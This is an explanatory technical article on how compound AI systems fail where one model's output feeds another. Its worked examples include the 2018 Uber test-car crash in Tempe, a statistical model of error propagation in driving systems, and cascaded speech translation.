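# Failures at the boundaries between component models in AI systems

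## How AI systems are built from several models, and what a boundary failure is

Many everyday AI systems contain more than one trained model. A phone app that translates a photographed menu may use one model to find the text in the picture, another to turn the marks into letters, and a third to translate the words. Such an app can fail even when each model works as well as it did in its makers' tests, because a model may handle the test inputs well but another model's output badly.

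*The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "compound AI system" for any system that handles an AI task with several interacting parts. The parts can be separate models, repeated calls to one model, search components or outside tools. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) notes that the term overlaps with "multi-agent system" and "language model pipeline", and that writers often use the three terms interchangeably.

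A component model is one trained model, or one part with its own job, inside a larger system. A boundary is the place where one component's output becomes another's input, and the interface is the form in which information crosses it, such as a label, a line of text, or a list of numbers. The upstream component supplies the output, and the downstream component uses it.

### Four layouts

Engineers join components in four basic ways, and large systems mix them.

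In a chain, such as the menu app, each component works on the output of the one before. The translation model never receives the photograph, so if the reading model misreads "clams" as "clans", the translation model gets a correctly spelled English word with no sign of the error.

A merge combines several outputs into one. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes a car in which the cruise control, the emergency brake and the map may each suggest a different speed, and the system takes the lowest. This rule guards against one component suggesting too high a speed, but not against one suggesting too low a speed, such as walking pace on a motorway.

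When a system chooses between models, a component called a router decides which one handles the input. A help service might send simple questions to a cheap language model and hard ones to an expensive one. Zaharia and colleagues cite FrugalGPT, which learns a routing rule from a small set of examples and can cut costs by up to 90% while matching the quality of the best single service. When the router chooses badly, the question goes to a model that handles it poorly, and that model usually answers anyway.

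In a loop, outputs return as inputs, sometimes through the outside world. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a web page on which one model selects products and another selects related reviews. A change in the products alters what visitors click, and the review model adapts to those clicks. Each model therefore affects the other's inputs, even though the two exchange no messages.

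### Why builders keep the models separate

The alternative is joint training, in which engineers train all the components together on the final task and use the final error to adjust each one. For the menu app, this would take many photographs of menus paired with finished translations. Few such pairs exist, but there are plenty of photographs with marked text and, separately, plenty of translated sentences. Kästner and colleagues make the same point about image-captioning programs, where the component that composes sentences can learn from captions without pictures.

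*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lists several other obstacles, some of them organisational. A cloud provider may own one of the models, so its customers cannot alter it. Different teams may build different parts. One model may need retraining every few hours, which would be impractical for a large language model. Some useful components, such as certain decision trees, are not differentiable, so training cannot pass the final error back through them.

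Cost and control are also reasons to build a system from several parts. A company can use a small model where it is good enough, add a search component for facts newer than the training data, or filter a model's answers before a customer reads them. Separate parts are easier to inspect, since an engineer can read the text that passes between them. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) note in *Specifications* that with a single large model, finding the root of a wrong output is hard even for someone who has all its parameters.

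An AI system doesn't have to be split into several models. Some entrants in an image-captioning competition trained a single model for the whole task, and some researchers on self-driving cars train one network to compute the steering angle from raw sensor input.

### Faults inside a component and failures between components

A component has an internal fault when it gives a wrong output for the kind of input on which its makers trained and tested it. A boundary failure is a wrong system output that arises because a component received inputs, or relied on assumptions about them, that its training regime did not cover. (The training regime is the data, objective and procedure that produced the model.)

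A boundary failure can happen even when the upstream output is correct. Suppose the text finder in the menu app crops each line very tightly. Every crop contains the whole line, so the finder passes its test. But the reading model learned from crops with a white margin, so it misreads the letters at the edges. Neither team would find a bug in its own part.

More often, the two kinds of trouble occur together. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) tests a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, in which a detector labels objects near the track and certain labels start one of five classifiers. For example, the label "speed sign" starts the classifier that reads the speed limit. If the detector labels a speed sign as a signal, the signal classifier receives a picture for which it has no right answer. The detector's mistake is an internal error, and the classifier's is a propagated error,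 meaning one caused by a faulty input from upstream. An engineer can check for a propagated error by giving the classifier a correct input and seeing whether the mistake goes away.

Chowdhury and D'Souza added artificial fog, snow, blur and other disturbances to railway images and compared each component's output with its output on the clean image. They then scored each component's share in the failures. In fog, the detector scored 0.45, the speed-sign classifier 0.30 and the main-signal classifier 0.10. In snow, the scores were 0.22, 0.13 and 0.03. The scores don't add up to one, as the paper's own formula requires, so their ordering is probably more trustworthy than their values. The method also measures only consistency, so a component that makes the same mistake with and without fog passes.

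Chowdhury and D'Souza also warn that the first component to fail a check may not be the cause of the problem, because a slight upstream error can pass an incomplete check and cause a failure later. The worst case is a silent failure, in which no check fails and every component keeps running and reports no fault while the final output is wrong. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, found this pattern in about half of 150 production incidents.

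### Regions of validity

Fog on the railway is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs engineers used to train or test a model and the inputs it receives in use. Distribution shift can also arise inside a compound system. Wu and colleagues observe that replacing an upstream model may change the downstream model's inputs even though the test set stays the same.

The harm a shift does depends on where the new inputs fall. A local model is accurate only for part of the range of possible inputs, called its region of validity. Engineers who model physical processes build local models on purpose. The standard method, according to *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019), is to choose several operating points and fit a simple linear model to each. Between those points, the prediction is a weighted sum of the linear models' predictions, with weights that depend on the system's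 current position.

A small calculation shows what can go wrong between two models. Let the true relation be y = x², and let two straight-line models touch the curve, y = 0 at x = 0 and y = 4x − 4 at x = 2. Each line's error is the square of the distance from its point of contact. At x = 1 both lines give 0, while the true value is 1. Now suppose that 95 of 100 test points lie within 0.1 of a point of contact, where the nearer line is off by at most 0.01, and the other five lie at x = 1. The average error is below 0.06, which looks acceptable even though the error at x = 1 is 1.

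Blending does not help here, since any weighted average of 0 and 0 is 0. It helps when the two models err in opposite directions, or when one of them is still fairly good. *Locality Blended Next Generation Reservoir Computing For Attention Accuracy* (2025) recommends blending for switching gradually between models that get worse with distance from their centres. With positive weights that sum to one, a blend is never worse than the worse of its two models, though it can be worse than the better one.

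Published cases show the same weakness. In *Model fusion for efficient learning of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2024), two linear models fitted at input settings of 0.1 and 0.3 both predicted poorly at 0.2, where a fused model did well. In *Dual-Regime Hybrid Aerodynamic Modeling of Winged Blimps With Neural Mixing*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) modelled a small airship that behaves like an aeroplane at higher speeds and small angles to the airflow, and like a drifting balloon when it is slow or steeply tilted. They fitted one model to each regime, then trained a small neural network on flights from the intermediate conditions to set how much each model contributes. Across 1,320 flights, the learned mixture predicted the motion better than either model alone or a mixing rule fixed in advance.

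Fitting one model to the whole range can also reduce accuracy. *Energy-Stable Parametric Operator Inference across Regime Transitions* (2026) reports that, for rising plumes whose behaviour changes qualitatively across the range, a single set of basic shapes fitted to all the data compromises between the two regimes and captures neither well. With either design, an average over all test points can hide the weak part of the range, so engineers need enough test points there and a separate score for it.

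### The accuracy of two steps in a row

Take a chain of two components, A and then B, and call the system right when B's final output is right. Then

P(system right) = P(A right) × P(B right given A right) + P(A wrong) × P(B right given A wrong).

Suppose A is right in 95% of cases, and B is right in 95% of the cases A got right and 10% of the cases A got wrong. B is then right in 90.75% of all cases, since 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.9025 + 0.005 = 0.9075.

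Suppose the inputs shift to foggy scenes. A's accuracy falls to 0.80. B's accuracy on A's correct outputs falls to 0.85, because fog makes the image of the sign greyer even when A places the box correctly. The recovery rate stays at 0.10, so the system's accuracy becomes 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.70. An engineer who retested only A and kept the old figure for B would have forecast 0.78.

The formula always holds, but its terms are hard to measure. A standalone test of B uses fixed and usually clean inputs, so it gives neither of the two conditional probabilities. Measuring P(B right given A wrong) requires running B on A's actual mistakes, and measuring P(B right given A right) requires running it on A's actual correct outputs. Those correct outputs can differ in form from the clean test inputs, and they leave out every case that was too hard for A.

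A system's accuracy depends on whether its components fail on the same cases, which their standalone scores don't show. Suppose components A and B each score 95 out of 100 on their own clean tests, B is as accurate on A's correct outputs as on clean inputs, and B recovers from one in ten of A's errors. If B's five failures fall on the same cases as A's five, the system is right 95.5% of the time. If they fall on five other cases, it is right 90.5% of the time.

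Multiplying the two scores, 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, is therefore valid if B is as accurate on A's correct outputs as in its standalone test and never recovers from an error by A. For longer sequences, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) similarly assumes that each step has the same accuracy, independent of the others, and that no step repairs an earlier mistake. Under those assumptions, a process with step accuracy p succeeds over t steps with probability p to the power t. At p = 0.99, this probability falls below 0.5 at about step 69.

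They then tested whether step accuracy stays constant, using a loop in which a language model's earlier answers remain part of its input. The model had a list of words with a number for each, and each turn it received one word and added that word's number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best performer in this test, was nearly perfect on the first step, but by turn 15 fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. The researchers next planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though the researchers scored only whether the new number had been added correctly. Larger models had the same weakness. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not, so the independence assumption may be roughly right for some models and badly wrong for others.

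A system test, which runs the components together with each one fed by the others, captures the conditional terms. A single end-to-end score does not show which component to repair, so engineers also have to record what crosses each boundary. They cannot simply reuse the results of earlier component tests either. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that these results are weaker evidence after integration because an embedded component no longer receives the inputs the tester supplied, and that any memory the component keeps widens the gap between testing and use.

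### Entanglement, and the contrast with ordinary software

A 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues at Google is about technical debt, the later maintenance work that quick solutions create. They argue that one source of this debt is entanglement. A learned model mixes all its inputs, so a change in one input can change how the model uses all the others. They summarize this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

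Improving one input to a model can reduce how much the model relies on its other inputs. For example, a model that estimates room temperature from two equally noisy thermometers does best with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Replacing the first thermometer with one whose error variance is a quarter as large changes the best weights to 0.8 and 0.2. Retraining the model therefore reduces the second thermometer's weight by more than half, even though that thermometer hasn't changed.

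Changing one component can make the whole system less accurate if the models that depend on it are not retrained. Suppose an upstream sensor has always read two degrees too high and the downstream model has learned to subtract two. If someone corrects the sensor without retraining the model, the final output will be two degrees too low. An upgrade can also cause problems when a system averages the outputs of several models. Averaging works well largely because the models make different mistakes, so an upgrade that improves one model but makes its remaining errors more like the others' can lower the accuracy of the whole.

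Sculley and colleagues write from experience and give no figures for how often the problems they describe happen. Wu and colleagues say that a better upstream model often helps the models downstream, but they show that it can also make a downstream model worse, even after that model is retrained. They call this a self-defeating improvement.

Ordinary software has a defence against boundary failures: the specification, a written description of what a component accepts and what it must return. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a tax program in which one part computes income, another computes deductions, and another writes the return. For any given input, each part is either correct or not, so a programmer can find the faulty part by checking them in turn. Repairing a part never makes the whole program less correct, although it may expose a bug elsewhere that the old one had masked.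 No comparable specification exists for "find the text in this photograph". Engineers use a learned model for that task because nobody can write the rule down, and instead of a specification they have the model's accuracy on a sample of inputs.

The contrast is one of degree, as Kästner and colleagues acknowledge. Most ordinary software has only loose specifications, and its parts can interfere with each other too. They describe two add-ons for a blog, one that replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast and one that turns typed smileys into pictures. If the smiley add-on runs first, it replaces the ":]" at the end of the tag with a picture, and the weather add-on no longer recognizes the tag. Once someone notices the problem, a programmer can permanently fix the order in which the add-ons run.

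The usual precaution for learned components is cruder. Sculley and colleagues suggest giving the downstream model a frozen copy of the upstream output until engineers have fully checked the new version. That copy may be out of date, and somebody has to maintain both versions.

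## The 2018 Uber test-car crash: a changed label erased the object's history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car running in automated mode struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), report HAR-19/03 of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

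The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system tracked her from then on, but it recognized an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. One reason for the delay was a rule at the boundary between two components. Whenever the software changed its label for an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

### From the sensors to the steering

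The car had one lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), eight radars and eleven cameras. The perception software combined their data, tracked each object it detected, calculated the object's speed and heading, and gave it one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". The software gave some sensors priority over others, and recent observations priority over older ones.

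The path predictor used the object's label and its tracking history, the record of where the object had been. It assigned the object a goal based on the label. A vehicle in a travel lane, for example, normally got the goal of following that lane in the direction of traffic. The predictor combined the goal with the history to generate several possible paths, and updated them with each new position. The motion planner then compared these paths with the car's own. If they crossed, it adjusted the car's speed or steering, or began a separate emergency procedure.

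Several links in this chain were design rules. NTSB mentions machine learning as a general feature of developing such systems, but its explanation of the crash doesn't depend on which components Uber had trained. The rules that mattered were these:

- If an object's label changed, the predictor no longer considered its tracking history when generating a new path.
- An object labelled "other" got no goal. The software treated its current position as fixed, and did not consider it a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.
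- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no goal either. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's observed speed, but only while the label stayed "pedestrian".

The first rule is plausible because a new label may mean that the sensors have picked up a different object, which would make the old positions misleading. But the rule works only if the labels of real objects are fairly stable, and nothing upstream guaranteed that.

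### The recorded timeline

The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second, in the right-hand of two through lanes. The woman was crossing from the car's left to its right. The table is based on data Uber gave the investigators.

| Seconds before impact | Label and sensor | Predicted path | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | Detected the object and estimated its speed |
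| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | Treated the object as new, with no history and no known speed |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | Changed the label, so had no history to use |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left through lane, beside the car | Kept the label, and used the goal and the short new history |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times (lidar) | Static after each change, otherwise along the left lane | Lost the history at each change |
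| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | Changed the label, so had no history to use |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane | Kept the label, and used the goal and the short new history |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Static; partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around the object on its right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane; fully in its path | Found the steering plan no longer possible, and began to suppress braking |
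| 0.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane; fully in its path | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The car did slow slightly before the emergency, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, the predictor always forecast either that the object would stay where it was or that it would travel along the left lane. Neither forecast included the sideways movement that was bringing the woman into the car's lane. The plan at 1.5 seconds was worse than no plan, because it steered the car to the right of an object it treated as stationary, when the woman was moving right.

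The software labelled the woman a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, so by the end of that period the predictor had about a second of unbroken history. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The lane-following goal apparently outweighed her observed movement, which suggests that keeping the history would not have been enough without also changing how the predictor used it. The NTSB likewise gives three causes for the wrong prediction: the software never labelled her a pedestrian, it discarded the history of relabelled objects, and it had no goal for a person crossing outside a crosswalk.

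The system reported no sensor or system failure on the trip, so in that respect this was a silent failure.

Uber's fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode. A test car was the striking vehicle in two of them. In one it hit a bent bollard, and in the other it hit a parked car after the operator had taken over. These figures don't show how often a label changed while a person was in the road, or how often an operator intervened before such a change led to a crash.

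A standalone test of the predictor could easily miss the problem too. If the test used tracks with correct, steady labels, it would never trigger the rule that discards history. A better test would feed the predictor label sequences from the real perception software, including changes of label, and check whether the predicted path jumps when the object's movement hasn't changed. Measuring the perception software's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either. Software that called the woman a vehicle throughout would have scored zero on her, the same as software that alternated between vehicle and other, but only the alternating labels would have erased her history.

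### An illustration: what a retained history would have predicted

The following calculation assumes that the woman walked at a steady 1.4 metres per second, an illustrative pace that the investigators did not measure.

At 3.9 seconds before the impact, the pedestrian had just entered the left through lane. The radar had detected her 1.7 seconds earlier, so a tracker that kept its history would by then have recorded 2.4 metres of sideways movement (1.7 s × 1.4 m/s). The lane was 13.6 feet (4.15 metres) wide, so at the same speed she would reach the edge of the car's lane after 3.0 seconds (4.15 m / 1.4 m/s). At the moment of impact she would be 5.46 metres from the near edge of the left lane (3.9 s × 1.4 m/s), which is 1.3 metres inside the car's lane.

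A simple straight-line extrapolation would therefore have predicted a conflict 3.9 seconds ahead, when the car was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact. To stop from 20 metres per second in that distance, it needed a steady deceleration of 20² / (2 × 74) = 2.7 m/s². Uber allowed its software to brake at up to 7 m/s², so this would have been ordinary braking. When the late prediction came, 1.2 seconds before impact, the recorded speeds imply that about 22 metres remained. Stopping in that distance required 19.3² / (2 × 22) = 8.5 m/s², which was beyond the software's limit.

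Real position measurements are noisier than these, so a tracker needs some time to distinguish walking from measurement error. The assumed pace is probably a little slow, because the lidar placed the object partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before the impact, earlier than in the illustration. A faster pace would have made the sideways movement easier to detect.

After the crash, Uber changed the predictor so that it used all of an object's earlier positions even when the label changed. Uber also allowed the software to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Joint training is a possible remedy when the components on both sides of a boundary are learned, but here engineers could directly rewrite the rule that discarded the object's history.

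Uber then replayed the crash data through a September 2018 version of the software. It reported that this version labelled the woman a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. The replay doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the object's history, because the new version contained other changes, as NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes. And since the new version labelled the woman correctly at that distance, the replay may have barely tested the new treatment of changed labels.

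### The second without braking

The late prediction triggered another design rule. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or changing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path, or the operator took control. The software did not alert the operator when the suppression began.

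Uber told the investigators that it had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. If the danger remained after one second, the software checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

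In Tempe, the car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres during the suppression. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the operator took the wheel 0.18 seconds later. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Tempe police calculated that the car could have slowed at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road, so the software's limit of 7 m/s² was a design choice. Hard braking from the start of the emergency would at least have greatly reduced the impact speed.

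The NTSB accepted that a short suppression may be reasonable in a system under development, where engineers expect errors. It objected to combining that delay with software that did not brake hard once a crash was unavoidable and relied on a single operator to intervene. Uber later removed the suppression, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash.

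Uber's solution to another boundary problem removed a layer of protection. The car had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to decide which system's command took priority.

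Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance, though Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, obtained similar results on a closed course with a motorized dummy and a bicycle. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on priority rules for the brakes, which allowed both systems to run together.

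### Probable and contributing causes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was visually distracted by her personal phone throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show on it. She looked down towards the phone about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the woman and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

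The investigators listed three contributing causes at Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of the operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. They traced all three to a poor safety culture. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video, and about five months before the crash it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The investigators also listed two contributing causes outside Uber: the woman crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing.

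The loss of tracking history is therefore one part of the explanation. The investigators included it among the functional limitations whose risks Uber had failed to manage. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, but the software would still have discarded an object's history when its label changed. Uber might have recorded her intervention as a successful takeover without recording why the car had needed one.

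### A statistical model of propagated errors in driving systems

The Tempe record shows how wrong labels produced wrong paths in a single case. To estimate how often upstream errors cause downstream ones, engineers need data on many errors and a way to separate propagated errors from those a component would have made anyway. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the latter primary errors. Separating the two is difficult because an error log records only when and in which component each error occurred, not its cause.

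Their model divides the rate at which a downstream component makes errors into two parts. With one upstream component, the rate at time t is

rate(t) = λ₀ + Σ α × exp(−β × (t − tⱼ)).

λ₀ is the constant rate of primary errors. The sum runs over all earlier upstream errors, at times tⱼ. Each error immediately raises the downstream error rate by α, and the increase decays exponentially at a speed set by β. If α is zero, errors do not propagate. If there are several upstream components, each has its own α and β.

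In a numerical test with artificial data, Pan and colleagues set the primary rate at 0.5 errors per unit of time. Each of two upstream components made 0.2 errors per unit of time, and each of those errors caused 0.3 downstream errors on average. Propagation therefore added 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.12 to the downstream rate, about a fifth of the 0.62 total. With β at 0.3, the effect of an upstream error halved every 2.3 units of time.

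Fitting the model is slow because any earlier upstream error might have caused a given downstream error. The researchers therefore divided the record into windows and looked for causes only within the same window. When the windows were too short, the fitted model attributed upstream errors to the downstream component. With 500 windows in a record of 5,000 time units, the estimated primary rate rose to 0.533 and the estimated propagation strength fell from the true 0.30 to about 0.25. An engineer who inspects only the moments just before each failure could make the same mistake.

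For their main test, Pan and colleagues used a driving simulator. They injected errors into two object detectors, one for camera images and one for lidar data, and recorded the errors of the component that combined the detectors' outputs to locate objects. They took the injection probabilities from published studies of bad weather. In fog, for example, each detector had an error probability of 0.60. Some runs had errors throughout their 200 seconds, while others had them only from 50 to 100 seconds and from 150 to 200. The researchers fitted the model to the first 180 seconds of each run and predicted the number of errors in the last 20.

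Across 30 repetitions of each scenario, their model had the lowest average prediction error overall, but its advantage was clear only when the injected errors were intermittent. When they were continuous, three standard reliability models that do not account for propagation did about as well, since a steady error rate is easy to predict without knowing its cause. The intermittent test also favoured a model that responds to recent events, because the test's final 20 seconds fell inside a period of injected errors, while a model with one constant rate averaged over 80 seconds with injections and 100 without.

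The decay term is based on the assumption that new sensor data soon correct or replace old errors. In Tempe, new data sometimes did the opposite, because the system discarded what it had established from earlier observations each time the label changed. The constant primary rate is also a simplification, because it does not allow for runs of a component's own errors over successive frames. Pan and colleagues have not yet fitted the model to real road data, which they name as the next step.

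## Speech translation: passing text from a recogniser to a translator

Speech translation gives clearer evidence about propagated errors than driving does, because researchers have built speech translation systems both with and without a boundary between components. In a system with the boundary, called a cascade, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio in its original language and a translator turns the transcript into another language. A direct model translates the audio without needing a transcript.

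In a cascade, the recogniser learns from recordings with transcripts, while the translator learns mostly from edited, punctuated text such as news articles and parliamentary records. Translated speech is much scarcer. IWSLT, a yearly workshop that runs speech translation contests, publishes a standard list of training data for entrants. The English to Japanese list in its *Offline ST track* (2026) has one collection of translated speech and five of translated text.

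### One misheard word

Suppose someone at a noisy harbour says, "Um, the boat hit the dock, so they have to repair it." The recogniser outputs "um the boat hit the duck so they have to repair it". A translator working into German then writes "Ente" (duck) instead of "Steg" (landing stage). Because German articles and pronouns follow the gender of the noun, the translator also writes "die" instead of "den" for "the", and "sie" instead of "ihn" for "it". One wrong letter in the transcript therefore causes three wrong words in a fluent German sentence, and neither component reports a fault.

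This is a propagated error, because the translator would have written "Steg" if given the correct transcript. A person might suspect a mistake because people don't repair ducks. A translation model could use the same clue, but edited text gives it few examples to learn from, because writers rarely confuse the two words.

A transcript can differ from the text the translator was trained on even when every word is right. *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise* (Sperber and Paulik, 2020) points out that some recognisers produce no punctuation. Without punctuation, "we can start now no one is waiting" has two readings, depending on which sentence "now" belongs to. Hesitations and false starts also reach the translator, though editors normally remove them from written text.

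In *Direct Speech Translation for Automatic Subtitling* (2022), a direct model beat a cascade trained on the same data by an average of 3.9 points of BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for how closely a translation matches the wording of a reference translation. Wrong sentence breaks probably explain part of this gap. The cascade's translator worked on one subtitle at a time, so a subtitle that ended in the wrong place could cut off words the translator needed.

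Names cause trouble because many are rare in any training set. *CVSS Corpus and Massively Multilingual Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2022) describes a system that translated German speech into English text and passed the text to a speech synthesiser. For "Mogadischu", the German name of Somalia's capital, the first model wrote "UgoDIShu". The synthesiser treated this as four words and pronounced the D and the I as separate letters, which made the name unintelligible. A direct speech-to-speech model mostly copied the sound of the name. People could understand its output, but the speech recogniser used to score the test could not recognise the name. Overall, the direct models in those experiments did not translate better than the cascades.

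### What the transcript leaves out

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, sets a limit on every cascade. Let M be what the speaker meant, X the audio, S the transcript and T the translation. If the translator works from S alone, then

I(M; T) ≤ I(M; S) ≤ I(M; X).

Here I(M; S), the mutual information between M and S, is how much knowing the transcript reduces uncertainty about the meaning. Each step can preserve or lose information about what the speaker meant, but cannot add any. *Information Loss in the Human Auditory System* (2018) applies the same inequality to a human listener, who cannot get more information about a word than the noisy sound contains.

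A plain transcript leaves out tone of voice, among other things. Sperber and Paulik use the question "Will you have cheese or jam?" The speaker may be offering exactly two things or giving two examples from a longer list, and in English only the intonation shows which. Japanese uses different words for the two questions, so a translator has to choose between them. If both meanings are equally common and nothing else in the conversation helps, a translator that has the transcript but not the audio can expect to choose correctly at most half the time.

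The transcript also omits how uncertain the recogniser was about each word. "Duck" looks the same whether the vowel was clear or "dock" scored almost as high. The inequality still applies when the translator uses general knowledge. That knowledge can help with "duck" because the word "repair" is still in the transcript, but if the speaker had said only "the boat hit the dock", the transcript would contain no such clue.

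The inequality describes how much information is available, but a direct model may fail to use the extra information it has. *Does Joint Training Really Help Cascaded Speech Translation?* (2022) reports that a text translator given perfect transcripts but no audio clearly outperformed every speech translation model in the study. In those tests, losing the tone of voice mattered less than getting the words wrong. Ordinary test sets may also contain few sentences like the one about cheese and jam.

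### Changing what crosses the boundary

One remedy is to train the translator on the recogniser's real output. Engineers run the recogniser on recordings that already have translations, preferably ones it was not trained on, because it makes unrealistically few errors on its training recordings. They pair each transcript, errors included, with the correct translation and continue training the translator on these pairs. After enough examples in which "duck" appears near "repair" and the translation has "Steg", the translator becomes more likely to choose "Steg" in that context.

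When translated recordings are scarce, engineers can take ordinary written sentences with existing translations and imitate transcript errors in the source text. They delete commas, insert "um", or replace words with similar-sounding ones.

Lam, Schamoni and Riezler (2020), in *Cascaded Models With Cyclic Feedback For Direct Speech Translation*, used the translator's results to improve the recogniser and fine-tuned the translator on several recogniser outputs. From German to English, their cascade beat a direct model by up to 3.8 BLEU points on one test set and 5.1 on another. Both systems used the same data and had components of the same architecture. Because the baseline was a direct model rather than an unadapted cascade, these figures don't show how much adapting the components contributed.

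Adaptation fits the translator to the typical errors of one recogniser, so engineers may have to repeat it when they replace the recogniser. Tests on clean text do not reveal this dependence. A translator that has learned to treat "duck" as a likely recognition error may also mistranslate a sentence that really is about a duck.

A second remedy is to pass on several candidate transcripts. In principle, the system should choose the translation T with the highest value of

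Σ P(T | S) × P(S | X),

where the sum runs over all possible transcripts S. This is far too many to compute, so the simplest cascade keeps only the most probable transcript. Suppose the recogniser gives "duck" a probability of 0.40, "dock" 0.35, and "dock" with an extra "um" 0.25. The simple cascade passes on "duck". But if the translator turns both of the other candidates into the same German sentence, that sentence has a total probability of 0.60 and should win.

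Engineers can translate a short list of candidates separately, which multiplies the computing time, or store them as a lattice, a graph in which candidates share their common parts. Sperber and Paulik cite work in which lattices helped most when the audio was difficult. *Does Joint Training Really Help Cascaded Speech Translation?* found that, on average, one of the recogniser's top four transcripts led to a translation no worse than the true transcript did. That result assumes a perfect choice among the four, which a real system may not make. *When End-to-End is Overkill* (2025) suggests that the translator can help with the choice, because a recogniser learns less about the patterns of language from its paired speech and text than a translator does from its own training data.

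### Joint training and its costs

A jointly trained direct model translates speech without first producing a transcript. The part that processes the audio passes on lists of numbers instead of words. Because these numbers can change gradually, unlike a choice of word, training can use errors in the translation to adjust the audio part. IWSLT accepts a model as "end-to-end" only if it uses no intermediate text or other discrete representation and every part used to produce the translation has been trained on the whole task.

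Recent direct systems often build on a large language model. An audio encoder turns sound into vectors, a small adapter converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the translation. The encoder and the language model usually begin as separately trained components. Joint training fits them to each other, which changes the boundary between them but largely leaves it in place.

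The main drawback of direct models is that they need a lot of data. *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (2019) compared a direct model with a cascade whose components had the same architecture. The direct model did better when both systems used all the training data, but worse when they used less. *Does Joint Training Really Help Cascaded Speech Translation?* describes a case in which the advantage of joint training disappeared once researchers added outside recognition and translation data.

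Most builders of direct models therefore add such data too, and Sperber and Paulik warn that this may bring back some of the cascade's weaknesses. Training on written text, for example, may make a model less sensitive to tone of voice.

### From the IWSLT contests to speech-capable language models

For years, cascades did best in the contests. The 2019 winner was a fairly simple cascade, according to Sperber and Paulik. *Long-form Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2023) reports that cascades were the best systems in 2022 and 2023 for offline translation, in which the system has the whole recording before it starts. *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation* (2025) notes that every entry in the 2024 offline task was a cascade.

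Contest results also reflect differences in teams, budgets and training data, so they can't show how much the boundary alone reduces translation quality. Outside the contests, the gap between direct and cascaded systems was sometimes small. *Towards Building Large Scale Datasets and State-of-the-Art Automatic Speech Translation Systems* (2024), which covers 14 Indian languages, found the two closely matched on a standard set of sentences read aloud.

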